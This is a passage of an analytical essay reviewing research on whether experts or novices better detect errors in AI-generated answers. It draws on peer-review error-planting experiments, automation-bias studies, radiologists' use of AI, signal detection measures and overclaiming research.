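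If the explanation is right, specialists overrated one kind of proposal in their own field, which supports the weak claim. It can't support the strong claim, because no novices reviewed the same proposals. Novices might have been even more impressed, or might have had no opinion about what makes an experiment in language processing original.

Novelty is particularly hard to judge by reading. A proposal that restates an obscure paper in new words looks original to anyone who doesn't know the paper, including most specialists. In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research documents for similarities to existing work. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched step for step, or borrowed from it heavily. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the people who wrote the original papers.

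Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to search for a source, whereas an ordinary reviewer scoring a proposal for novelty can go by whether it feels new. The experts found sources often enough to cast doubt on novelty scores from reviewers who hadn't searched. This fits the weak claim, because specialists seem able to find copying that specialists can also overlook. But the same experts did not review the same documents without the instruction, so the study can't show how many copies they would have missed. It also can't separate what the experts already knew from what they found by searching.

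### Evidence that experts can do worse

There is little direct evidence for the strong claim. The best-known example comes from the water-level task, which doesn't involve written answers. People see a tilted container and decide where the surface of the liquid should be. The correct surface is horizontal, however far the container tips. *The Price of Expertise* reports that waitresses and bartenders, who handle tilted glasses all day, preferred surfaces further from horizontal than comparison groups did. The suggested reason is that people who carry drinks learn to watch the liquid in relation to the glass instead of the ground.

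The same paper describes this as the only documented case its authors knew of in which performance declined with experience. Vasta and colleagues (1997) challenged even that case in *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*. Besides, carrying drinks is a practical skill, so a bartender who gets the task wrong isn't failing to apply physics they have learned. Memory research offers a closer parallel. *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* recounts that football experts are more likely than novices to "remember" teams that weren't on the list they studied.

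The evidence so far suggests that a tidy equation misleads experts less than other people, even though it seems like a cue that would work mainly on them. Eriksson's meaningless equation did not impress the graduates who knew the most mathematics. However, the equation was unrelated to the research it appeared in, which may have made it easier to dismiss. People asked how many animals Moses took on the ark often miss the error, but they notice it if the name is Nixon, and Eriksson's equation was closer to Nixon. A fairer test of the claim that some cues mainly fool experts would use an equation that belongs in the answer but contains one wrong value.

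The strong claim may also be hard to confirm even if the mechanism behind it is real, because novices who can't check an answer may accept nearly anything that reads well. If laypeople accept 90% of fluent wrong answers about enoxaparin, physicians can be misled by the familiar 40 mg dose very often and still do no worse than laypeople. Experts are most likely to do worse where novices are already wary, for instance when an answer is dense, technical and unpleasant to read.

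## The view that time and checking matter more than knowledge

A pharmacologist who approves the 40 mg dose may never have used her knowledge of the drug to check the dose against the patient's kidney function. People who hold the third view think most missed errors happen this way, and that checking therefore matters more than knowledge.

To catch an error, a grader has to examine the part of the answer that contains it and then recognise that it is wrong. The catch rate is therefore roughly:

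catch rate = share of errors examined × share of examined errors recognised

Suppose the pharmacologist examines 40% of errors and recognises 90% of those, so she catches 36%. A general physician with the drug label open examines 90% and recognises 60% of those, and so catches 54%. Learning more pharmacology could raise the pharmacologist's catch rate to 40% at most. If she examined twice as many errors, she would catch 72%.

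Research experience doesn't help graders judge a citation they don't look up. Nearly all the scientists who read AI answers about their own papers failed to check the citations, although anyone with a search engine could have done so.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Peer reviewers do a job close to grading. They read finished work in their own time, and journals choose them because they are qualified to judge it. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a general medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper the journal had accepted, put eight errors into it and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the errors on average. A few found four or five, and quite a lot found none.

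Godlee and her colleagues found that hiding the authors' identities from reviewers made no difference to how many errors they caught, and neither did making them sign their reports.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger experiment at the same journal. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers and sent the papers to about 600 reviewers, one at a time. On the first paper the reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors, according to Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. Some reviewers then attended a one-day workshop on appraising trials, others received a package to study at home, and the rest had no training. These are the average numbers of major errors, out of nine, that each group found afterwards:

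| Paper | No training | One-day workshop | Home-study package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper. In the third, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' initial performance. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, estimates the benefit of training at about half an error, with low certainty.

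Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the poor results. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviews in this experiment took an average of 117 minutes with training and 109 without. All three groups also spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones, yet they found slightly more of its errors. The papers differed, so this doesn't show that hurrying helps, but it is some evidence against the view that more time alone would fix the problem. More plausibly, reviewers can spend two hours on a paper without checking the parts that matter.

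The low counts also understate how well the reviewers decided whether to accept a paper. Even without training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. One serious fault is enough to reject a paper, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject it. But when the dose is the only fault in an AI answer, a grader who misses it has no other error to find.

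The counts also don't show why reviewers missed an error. They may not have examined that part of the paper, or they may have examined it and thought it was fine. Only the first explanation supports the third view.

EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes an experiment by Emerson, Warme and colleagues in which 210 reviewers each received one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether they described the main finding as positive or as no difference between the treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, although the methods were the same.

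The experiment was randomised, so a difference in knowledge between the two groups is an unlikely explanation. Some people who read the positive version probably missed errors that they would have noticed in the other version. The simplest explanation is that they checked the paper less carefully because they liked its result. Alternatively, they may have noticed just as many errors but mentioned fewer because they wanted the paper published. In either case the positive result acted as a surface cue, so the experiment also supports the view that experts have cues of their own. The two views are compatible here because a cue can mislead graders by making them check less carefully.

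### Experts and automated aids

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and complacency among people working with automated systems and decision aids. Complacency means monitoring a machine too little to notice when it goes wrong. It occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. They found both problems in experts and novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

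Parasuraman and Manzey give attention the central role in explaining why people follow bad suggestions. If lack of knowledge were the only cause, experts should rarely follow them. But a specialist who is busy with something else may not have enough attention left to use what she knows.

But finding a problem in both groups doesn't mean it is equally common in both. The review's conclusion would still be true if experts followed half as many wrong suggestions as novices. Conditions also matter, because a paid grader with one answer on the screen and an hour to spend may not have the competing tasks of a doctor who checks chatbot answers between patients.

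The conclusion about instructions is also a problem for the third view, because it suggests that telling graders to check won't be enough. Cochrane similarly reports that emails reminding peer reviewers to check the items on reporting checklists had little or no effect on how completely papers reported those items. A developer might do better to build the check into the task, for example by having the pharmacologist enter her own dose before she sees the chatbot's.

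Training may still help. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Most of the studies reported benefits, which depended partly on training and on whether clinicians trusted the system appropriately.

### Which radiologists gain from AI

If knowledge were the main protection against bad suggestions, more experienced radiologists might benefit more from an imperfect AI system, because they could use its good suggestions and ignore the rest. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Each read 60 cases, some with an AI system's predictions and some without, and estimated the probability of various conditions from 0 to 100. If the reference probability was 70 and a radiologist said 50,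 the error was 20 points. The researchers measured how much the predictions reduced each radiologist's average error.

Yu and colleagues ranked the radiologists by gain and split them in two. The upper half improved by about 0.47 points and the lower half got worse by about 0.36. The researchers then tried to use years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and experience with AI tools to predict who would gain, but none of these predicted it, alone or together. When all three were used, the radiologists expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09.

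Radiologists' accuracy without AI didn't predict how much they gained from it either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and gain on the same cases, each extra point of error without AI appeared to add about a third of a point of benefit. But a radiologist who misjudges several cases through bad luck will probably do better on the next reading with or without help, so the AI can appear to have improved a weak reader. When the researchers used separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

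The quality of the AI system's predictions mattered far more. When a prediction was within 20 points of the reference probability, it reduced the radiologists' error by about 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by about 17 points, although only 371 readings involved predictions that far off. Apparently, many of the radiologists couldn't tell when to ignore a prediction.

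Other findings about experience differ. *The virtual reference radiologist*, a small study of AI help with reading scans, found that the least experienced radiologists gained the most, but the overall improvement, from 75.4% to 78.3% correct, was not statistically significant. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies that found the effects of AI help varied with the clinicians' expertise.

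Even if Yu and colleagues are right, their result is weaker evidence for the third view than it first appears. A radiologist's gain is the benefit of good predictions minus the harm from bad ones. Specialists may learn less from the good ones but resist the bad ones better, and these differences could cancel out. The researchers also didn't measure how carefully anyone checked the predictions.

### What checking can't do without knowledge

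These studies mostly compare experts with other experts. Everyone in the X-ray study was a radiologist, and the BMJ's reviewers were people the journal already trusted to judge medical research. If they all knew enough to recognise most of the errors, further differences in knowledge would have little effect on the results, but that wouldn't mean a layperson could do the job. Studies of experience in code review, and an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, test more directly what experience adds.

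*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) has the same problem. It followed 306 reviewers at a specialist journal through 2,856 reviews, which editors rated for quality. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. But all 306 were experienced reviewers, and the editors rated each review as a whole rather than counting errors. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites evidence that a background in statistics or epidemiology does predict higher ratings.

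Skill also made a clear difference to accuracy in the X-ray study, though not to how much radiologists gained from AI. Those who were more accurate without AI were still more accurate with it. Average error with AI ranged from about 8 points among those who did best without it to about 15 among those who did worst. A hospital choosing someone to read X-rays, or a developer choosing a grader, would care more about this final accuracy than about who improved.

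Lack of knowledge also limits what effort can achieve. In the formula above, a layperson who examines every error but recognises only 10% of them will catch 10%, however long they spend. In GPQA, skilled non-experts did little better than guessing, even with plenty of time and web access.

Looking something up can even make a grader more confident in a wrong answer. A layperson who doesn't know that kidney function affects the dose could find the usual 40 mg on the enoxaparin label and conclude that the chatbot was right. The pharmacologist knows which line of the label to look for. Knowledge therefore affects both parts of the formula, because it helps a grader decide what to check and recognise what is wrong.

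### A result that would separate the views

To test the three views against each other, researchers could give specialists and outsiders the same answers, some correct and some containing an error that looks normal in the field. They would first confirm that the specialists knew the relevant facts. They would then randomly assign half of each group to read the answers once and the other half to check every figure and citation against a source. Each view predicts a different pattern of catch rates. The numbers here are invented, and they assume that every group wrongly rejects the same share of correct answers:

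| View | Specialists, one reading | Specialists, full check | Outsiders, one reading | Outsiders, full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge protects | 80% | 85% | 20% | 30% |
| Knowledge changes the cues (strong version) | 20% | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| Checking matters more | 30% | 85% | 20% | 70% |

In the last row, a full check adds at least 50 points for both groups, while being a specialist adds no more than 15. The third view would be wrong about specialists if they did well after one reading, and about outsiders if they still did badly after a full check.

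The third view and the weak version of the second, that experts miss some errors they should catch, both predict that specialists will do badly after one reading, but they differ over whether more care would help. People in the Moses experiments often missed mistakes even when they were looking for them, which suggests that careful reading isn't enough. But they were relying on memory, and comparing each name with Genesis would be a much stronger check.

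Specialists might also improve from 30% to 85% with a full check, while outsiders improved only from 20% to 30%. Checking would then make a big difference, but only for people who knew the subject. This outcome seems at least as likely as any row in the table, because the web helped GPQA's outsiders so little.

The researchers would have to word the instructions carefully. Telling the outsiders to "check every figure against a source" asks them for effort, but telling them to "check the dose for patients with failing kidneys" also gives them the most important thing the pharmacologist knows. If they then did as well as she did, that wouldn't show that knowledge hadn't mattered.

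## Better discrimination or a stricter threshold

The catch rates in the table above were invented on the assumption that every group wrongly rejects the same share of correct answers, but real groups may differ. If pharmacologists catch more wrong doses than general physicians do, they may be seeing errors that the physicians miss, or they may be rejecting more answers overall, including correct ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which separates these two explanations, to people who check AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

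### Two numbers from two rates

The theory assumes that each answer gives the grader an impression of how wrong it is. Impressions of correct answers form one bell curve, and impressions of wrong answers form another, centred higher on the scale. The curves overlap because some correct answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The grader flags every answer that seems more wrong than a certain cut-off.

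Discrimination, or d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, or c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the peaks. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives general formulas for both. If "yes" means flagging an answer as wrong, they become:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

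The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(10%) is about −1.28.

A positive c means that the grader is reluctant to flag. An answer has to seem quite wrong before they reject it, so their acceptance threshold is low. A strict grader has a negative c. The sign depends on what counts as "yes", and some studies of AI advice use it for accepting the advice, which reverses the sign. (Researchers can score claims to know invented terms with the same arithmetic, and there "yes" means claiming to know the term.)

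Here are three of the imaginary graders from the enoxaparin example:

| Grader | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by terminology alone | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Works out the dose | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Distrusts chatbots | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |

The grader who distrusts chatbots catches twice as many wrong answers as the grader who judges answers by their terminology, but also rejects more right answers and is slightly worse overall at telling the two apart.

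In Kücking and colleagues' wound study, where "yes" means that the skin shows maceration, the rates give a d′ of about 2.11 for the qualified staff and 1.27 for the rest. The two groups' thresholds (c) are almost the same, 0.13 and 0.10, so the qualified staff did better because they discriminated better, as the protection view predicts. But these are group averages for photographs, and graders can go wrong in more ways with a written answer.

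The BMJ's training experiment used only papers with errors, so the trained reviewers may have become more willing to report errors rather than better at finding them. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) addresses the same concern. Its training showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which could have taught them to call everything fake. Afterwards, their discrimination (d′) was 0.36 higher, while their threshold (c) had moved only 0.12 towards calling images AI-generated, a change that was not statistically significant.

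### Checking an AI judge

*EduPanel* reports enough detail to do the calculation for real graders of AI output. Its AI system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve raters from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and some teaching experience, first scored 12 videos without seeing the system's scores. In a second round, they saw each of the system's scores with the reasons for it, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could change their own score.

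The researchers warned the raters that the assistant could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some scores were deliberately false. The analysis compared 26 of these planted errors, each at least two points away from the system's original score, with 80 scores that were within a point of the reference. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as flagging the score. On this measure the raters caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores. Since z(44%) is about −0.15 and z(10%) is about −1.28:

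d′ = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13

c = −½ [−0.15 + (−1.28)] = 0.72

A grader who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 27% of correct scores has nearly the same d′ as the raters, with a c of about 0.04, but would look far more vigilant in a study that reported only catch rates. The raters' 44% catch rate is therefore partly a result of how rarely they flagged anything.

Some of that reluctance may come from where the researchers set the cut-off. If they had also counted the middle rating, 3, as a flag, both rates would probably have risen and c would have fallen, even with the same ratings.

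The raters changed their own scores in 21% of the 312 ratings with a planted error and 17% of the 960 with a correct system score. The researchers conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. But a rater who has already given a video a sound score has no reason to change it after noticing that the system's score is wrong. Revisions are also a poor measure of what the raters noticed. Counting a revision as detecting an error gives a d′ of about 0.15, compared with 1.13 from the same people's agreement ratings.

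The study provides little evidence on whether knowledge helps, because it had no novice group and the researchers left out planted errors that raters could identify only with knowledge from outside the video.

### Football teams that weren't on the list

Familiarity can also make people more willing to say yes. In *The Dark Side of Expertise*, Castel, McCabe and colleagues (2007) showed 40 students a list of 11 animals that share their names with American football teams, such as dolphins, broncos and bears, and a list of 11 body parts. After ten minutes on another task, the students wrote down the words they remembered.

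The researchers then gave everyone a 30-question football quiz and split the students into two equal groups by score. The higher scorers had remembered more of the animals on the list, but they had also falsely remembered more of three team animals that were not on it (eagles, panthers and cardinals). The two groups did equally well on body parts, so a difference in general memory doesn't explain the result. Castel and colleagues cite earlier work in which baseball experts and business students made similar mistakes with material from their own fields.

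The football fans produced more names of both kinds, which could be because they were readier to write down a familiar name. A fan who remembers that the list was full of teams can also think of other teams and write those down. The result therefore does not by itself show that knowledge can make people less accurate, as the strong version of the second view requires.

These explanations are hard to separate with a single pair of rates. Brady and colleagues (2022, *Psychonomic Bulletin & Review*) use the example of Tim and John, who each see 1,000 objects and later say which ones they recognise. It is "deceptively difficult" to work out from their answers who has the better memory.

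An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve helps separate discrimination from strictness because it uses several cut-offs. Graders rate how wrong each answer seems, for example from 1 to 5. The researcher works out the catch rate and the false rejection rate as if the grader had flagged only the 5s, then the 4s and 5s, and so on, and plots one rate against the other. Becoming stricter moves a grader along the same curve, while better discrimination raises the curve, so two graders whose results lie on the same curve differ only in their threshold.

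The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer seems more wrong to the grader than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The EduPanel raters had an area of 0.77, close to the roughly 0.79 that a d′ of 1.13 predicts if the two bell curves are equally wide.

*The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* applies ROC analysis to sports fans' false memories. Fans of American football and ice hockey tried to recognise team logos they had seen earlier in the experiment. They made more false alarms on logos from their own sport, but the ROC curves showed equally strong memory for both sports' logos. The fans said "old" more often to logos from their own sport, whether or not they had seen them earlier. Johnson, Simpson and Brady, who ran the experiment, think the fans found these logos familiar but struggled to tell whether the familiarity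 came from the experiment or from following the sport. In a second experiment with new photographs of games, the fans remembered photographs of their own sport better.

This weakens the case that expertise damages memory but doesn't quite refute Castel and colleagues. Recognising a logo is different from recalling a list unaided, and the newer work is a conference abstract that gives no sample sizes.

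A change in threshold can do harm even if the grader hasn't decided to be more lenient. If a polished layout made every answer, right or wrong, seem half a standard deviation sounder, a grader who started with EduPanel's rates would catch 26% of errors instead of 44%, and would wrongly reject 4% of correct answers instead of 10%. Their c would rise to 1.22, but their d′ would still be 1.13 because the layout raised right and wrong answers by the same amount. A researcher who looked only at d′ would therefore conclude that the layout had no effect.

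The familiar 40 mg dose could work on physicians in this way, making them more likely to accept every answer that contains it. A study testing whether experts have surface cues of their own therefore has to compare how far a cue shifts c in experts and in novices, as well as whether it lowers d′. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) raises both possibilities for language models that oversee other models' recommendations. A long series of careful steps might make errors harder to see, which would lower d′, or it might make the overseer more doubtful and lead it to reject more of everything.

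### When experts reject correct advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These are the same errors as false acceptance and false rejection. People who think of themselves as experts seem especially prone to false rejection.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance questions, each with four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, read the AI system's advice and could then switch. On the last two questions, the system always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. Among people who had received advice on every question, those with the highest opinion of their own financial skills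 (roughly the top quarter of the sample) switched 38.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the others.

Refusing to switch did no harm if the first choice was already good, but overall the self-rated experts' caution hurt their results. On those last two questions, they started slightly ahead, with 65% good choices against 61%, and finished behind, with 78% against 90%.

All the advice was good, so there is no catch rate and d′ can't be calculated. The self-rated experts might have been excellent at spotting bad advice if they had received any. The rest of the experiment makes a difference in threshold more likely, though. For a second group, the system withheld its advice on two of the earlier questions, which the researchers chose at random. Self-rated experts in this group accepted 53.3% of the final recommendations, although these were just as good. It is hard to see how two skipped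 questions could have changed anyone's ability to judge financial advice, but they could easily have changed how willing people were to take it. (Wolczynski and colleagues think the breaks spared the self-rated experts some mental effort. Their own analysis attributes only about two percentage points of the increase to this.)

Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than laypeople did, and that this made them less accurate. Similarly, Jussupow and colleagues reported in 2021 that experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. The second result could come from a stricter threshold alone, so it doesn't prove that experience helps people spot bad advice. A group that rejects more advice of every kind will ignore more correct advice and follow less wrong advice, even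 if it is no better at telling them apart.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated discrimination and threshold from ten datasets on people using AI advice, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and laypeople looking for faked videos. They concentrated on cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI system's. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from cases where the two agree. People rejected 80% of the wrong advice, but they also rejected 66% of the correct advice. Counting rejection as the "yes" response gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63, which means these people discriminated poorly and had a strict threshold for accepting advice. The same tendency appeared in all ten datasets, including those of endoscopists, who also rejected correct suggestions.

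Graders may do better than this. When the AI system was right and the person disagreed, the person had already got the question wrong, and may have judged the advice with the same misunderstanding. A grader who hasn't already committed to an answer doesn't have that problem.

Berger and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if a second person, who hadn't seen the AI system's answer, had settled each disagreement. The second person would have decided against the system in 47% of the cases where it was wrong and 29% of those where it was right. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.48, hardly better than before, but c changes from −0.63 to 0.31. On these rough averages, the two methods differ mostly in threshold. Final decisions were still about 4.5 percentage points more accurate with a second person than with ordinary advice, because the AI systems were right 77% of the time.

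More skilled people didn't seem to use a stricter threshold. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in discrimination (d′) or threshold (c) between people who did well without AI and people who did badly. Wolczynski and colleagues found that the effect of withholding advice depended on people's self-rated expertise, not on the accuracy of their first answers. The threshold may therefore follow self-rated expertise more closely than tested expertise, although the two papers used different tasks and neither tested this directly.

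*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a similar result for teams answering questions with AI help. A team's skill at answering questions didn't predict its skill at using AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice and one weak team followed too much bad advice, while the teams that best balanced these errors were of middling skill.

### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Wrong answers may well vary more than right ones, because some errors are glaring and others are subtle. By the formula, a grader who catches 44% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers has a d′ of 1.13. A grader who catches 60% and wrongly rejects 25% has a d′ of 0.93, so the first seems to discriminate better. But if the curve for wrong answers is one and a half times as wide as the curve for right ones, both results lie on the same ROC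 curve. The graders then discriminate equally well, and the second is stricter. With only one yes/no judgement per answer, we can't tell which interpretation is correct.

Few studies include enough wrong answers to measure one grader accurately. A rater who catches 11 of EduPanel's 26 planted errors has a catch rate of 42%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 61%. This uncertainty alone makes d′ uncertain by almost one unit, which is more than the difference between qualified and unqualified staff in the wound study. Pooling the raters gives a more precise estimate but can hide large differences in their thresholds.

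Perfect scores cause another problem, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds a half to the number of "yes" responses and one to the number of items. This can distort d′ in small samples. The imaginary grader who rejects all 20 wrong answers and all 80 right ones has no discrimination, but the correction changes the rejection rates to 97.6% and 99.4%, which gives a d′ of −0.52. The grader appears to do worse than guessing only because there were fewer wrong answers than right ones.

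The best threshold also depends on how common errors are. Of the two graders with almost the same d′, the first flags 44% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and the second flags 70% and 27%. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the first makes 146 mistakes and the second makes 273. If 500 are wrong, the first makes 330 and the second makes 285. A developer who worries more about missing a dangerous dose than about rejecting a correct answer might prefer the second grader in both cases. People may adjust their threshold to the error rate, since Bottoms and colleagues found that participants caught errors more often when errors were common. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong could therefore make graders look more vigilant than they would be at work.

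All of this depends on knowing which answers are wrong, and often only other experts can tell. In a biology video used for EduPanel, the narrator said that DNA replicates during prophase I, a stage of cell division, when it replicates before division begins. The AI system noticed the error, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If the researchers had taken the raters' consensus as the correct answer, flagging this error would have counted as a false rejection. An answer key written by experts can likewise omit the errors that those experts usually miss, making an outsider who notices them look like a bad grader.

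EduPanel's reference scores came from one researcher, who also read the AI system's comments. The area under the curve stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 under four other ways of setting the reference. But those alternatives relied on the raters' own scores, so they couldn't reveal a mistake that all the raters had made.

### What a study needs to report

Readers can tell better discrimination from a stricter threshold only if a grading study reports:

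- how many wrong answers each group caught and how many correct answers it rejected, as counts, and preferably for each grader as well
- the same counts with and without the surface cue, if the study tests one
- what share of the answers were wrong, and what the graders knew about that share
- how wrong each answer seemed to the grader on a scale, with the cut-off that the researchers used
- who decided which answers were correct, and whether those people could share the graders' blind spots
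- how the researchers measured expertise, with tested and self-rated expertise kept apart

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of people judging used-car prices with AI advice, comes close on the first point. It separately measures following and overriding advice, both when the advice is correct and when it is wrong. But it measures expertise with a single question about how familiar people are with assessing used-car prices, and it uses experts' answers as the correct ones.

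Researchers can also avoid much of the threshold problem by changing the task. Brady and colleagues recommend showing people two items and asking which one they saw before, because being quick to say "yes" doesn't help on that task. A grader could similarly see two versions of the enoxaparin answer, one with 30 mg and one with 40 mg, and say which is wrong. This would test more cleanly whether pharmacologists detect errors better than physicians do. But it would also be easier than ordinary grading, because the difference between the two versions would show both groups where to look.

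## Feeling expert and being expert

Wolczynski and colleagues identified their financial experts by asking people how skilled they were, and people can be wrong about that. Psychologists detect some of these mistakes with overclaiming tests, which ask people how well they know a list of terms, some of which don't exist. A grader who claims to know the invented terms might also accept a drug, theorem or laboratory method that a chatbot has made up.

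### Scoring claims to know what doesn't exist

The word "overclaiming" comes from Phillips and Clancy, who in 1972 asked consumers about items that were all fictitious. A list like that shows who overclaims but not who knows the subject. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues therefore mixed real items with invented ones. Their questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, such as fine arts, physical sciences and consumer products. Each category contains 12 real items and three plausible invented ones. People rate every item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well).

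The accuracy score is d′, which measures how well a person tells real items from invented ones. The bias score is c with its sign reversed, so a higher score means that the person claims to know things more readily. If any rating above 0 counts as a claim, the 137 students in one group claimed to know, on average, 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. Those averages give an accuracy of about 0.52 and a bias of about −0.41. Paulhus and colleagues instead calculated the scores for each student at all six possible cut-offs and averaged the results. Students with higher accuracy tended to do better on an IQ test, and those with higher bias tended to score higher on a measure of narcissism.

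The bias score can be misleading when the question is whether knowledge protects people, because it can rise with knowledge even when people claim no more invented items. For example, a better-informed student who claimed 70% of the real items and the same 25% of the invented ones would have higher accuracy, about 1.20, but also higher bias, about −0.08. *Vocabulary overclaiming* also points out that the number of invented terms people claim may depend on how familiar the researchers make those terms sound, and that people can exaggerate their knowledge of real terms too. A study of expertise therefore needs a separate test of what people know.

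### Experiments on self-rated expertise

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance, then asked about 15 specific terms. Most were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity", but "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit" were invented (Association for Psychological Science, *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*). The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms.

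The relationship between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming held independently of people's actual financial knowledge. Of two people who know equally much about finance, the one who rates that knowledge higher is more likely to claim to know about pre-rated stocks. Accounting for actual knowledge matters because people who rate themselves highly often do know more, so the relationship alone could mean that knowledge causes overclaiming.

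The second study showed that the effect is specific to a subject. People who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed in biology, and the same was true of literature and philosophy. According to Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, this held after the researchers accounted for how knowledgeable people thought they were in general, so general boastfulness doesn't explain the result. This is a problem for developers because a pharmacologist's high opinion of her knowledge of pharmacology would lead her to overclaim on the very questions she was hired to grade.

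To test whether people were knowingly exaggerating to show off, the researchers warned 49 participants in a third study that some of the terms were fictitious. The warning made people more likely to say they had never heard of a term, but self-rated experts were still more likely than others to claim knowledge of terms such as "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual". Paulhus and colleagues had seen a similar pattern among 239 students. Those who noticed a warning claimed less knowledge, but the more narcissistic students still claimed more than the rest. Telling graders that chatbots invent terms might therefore make all of them more careful without removing the difference between self-rated experts and others.

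The warning makes it less likely that people were deliberately showing off, though some may have bluffed anyway. Other evidence on motives is mixed. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* (Keller, Bieleke and colleagues, 2021) found no link between overclaiming and a group of traits that includes narcissism, but it did find a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence.

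In the fourth study, researchers changed how much people thought they knew about geography by randomly giving them an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of geography higher than the other two groups rated theirs. They were also more likely to claim to know places that don't exist, such as Lake Othello, Wisconsin (an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Impossible Knowledge*). All three groups recognised real places such as Philadelphia.

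Participants took randomly assigned quizzes, so the groups should have known about the same amount beforehand, and a quiz on famous cities can't have taught anyone much. This experiment is the strongest evidence that feeling expert itself causes overclaiming, though the easy quiz may instead have got people into the habit of recognising names. Either way, a developer who screens graders with an easy qualifying test might make them overclaim more.

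### What popular accounts got wrong

The 2015 experiments showed that people who *thought* they knew more overclaimed more, whatever they actually knew. Some popular accounts confused feeling expert with being expert. Fradera wrote that people "more knowledgeable in a given area" were more likely to overclaim, which the experiments didn't show. Business Insider headlined its article *The surprising danger of becoming an expert in your field*, although the article itself refers to "self-proclaimed experts".

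Fradera's account does include a reason why real knowledge might lead to overclaiming. The invented words "meta-toxin" and "retroplex" may seem familiar to someone who knows "metabolic", "retrograde" and "complex", but a person who knew no biology would have nothing to connect them to. If this were the main cause of overclaiming, biologists should overclaim the most, as the strong version of the second view predicts.

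### What real knowledge does

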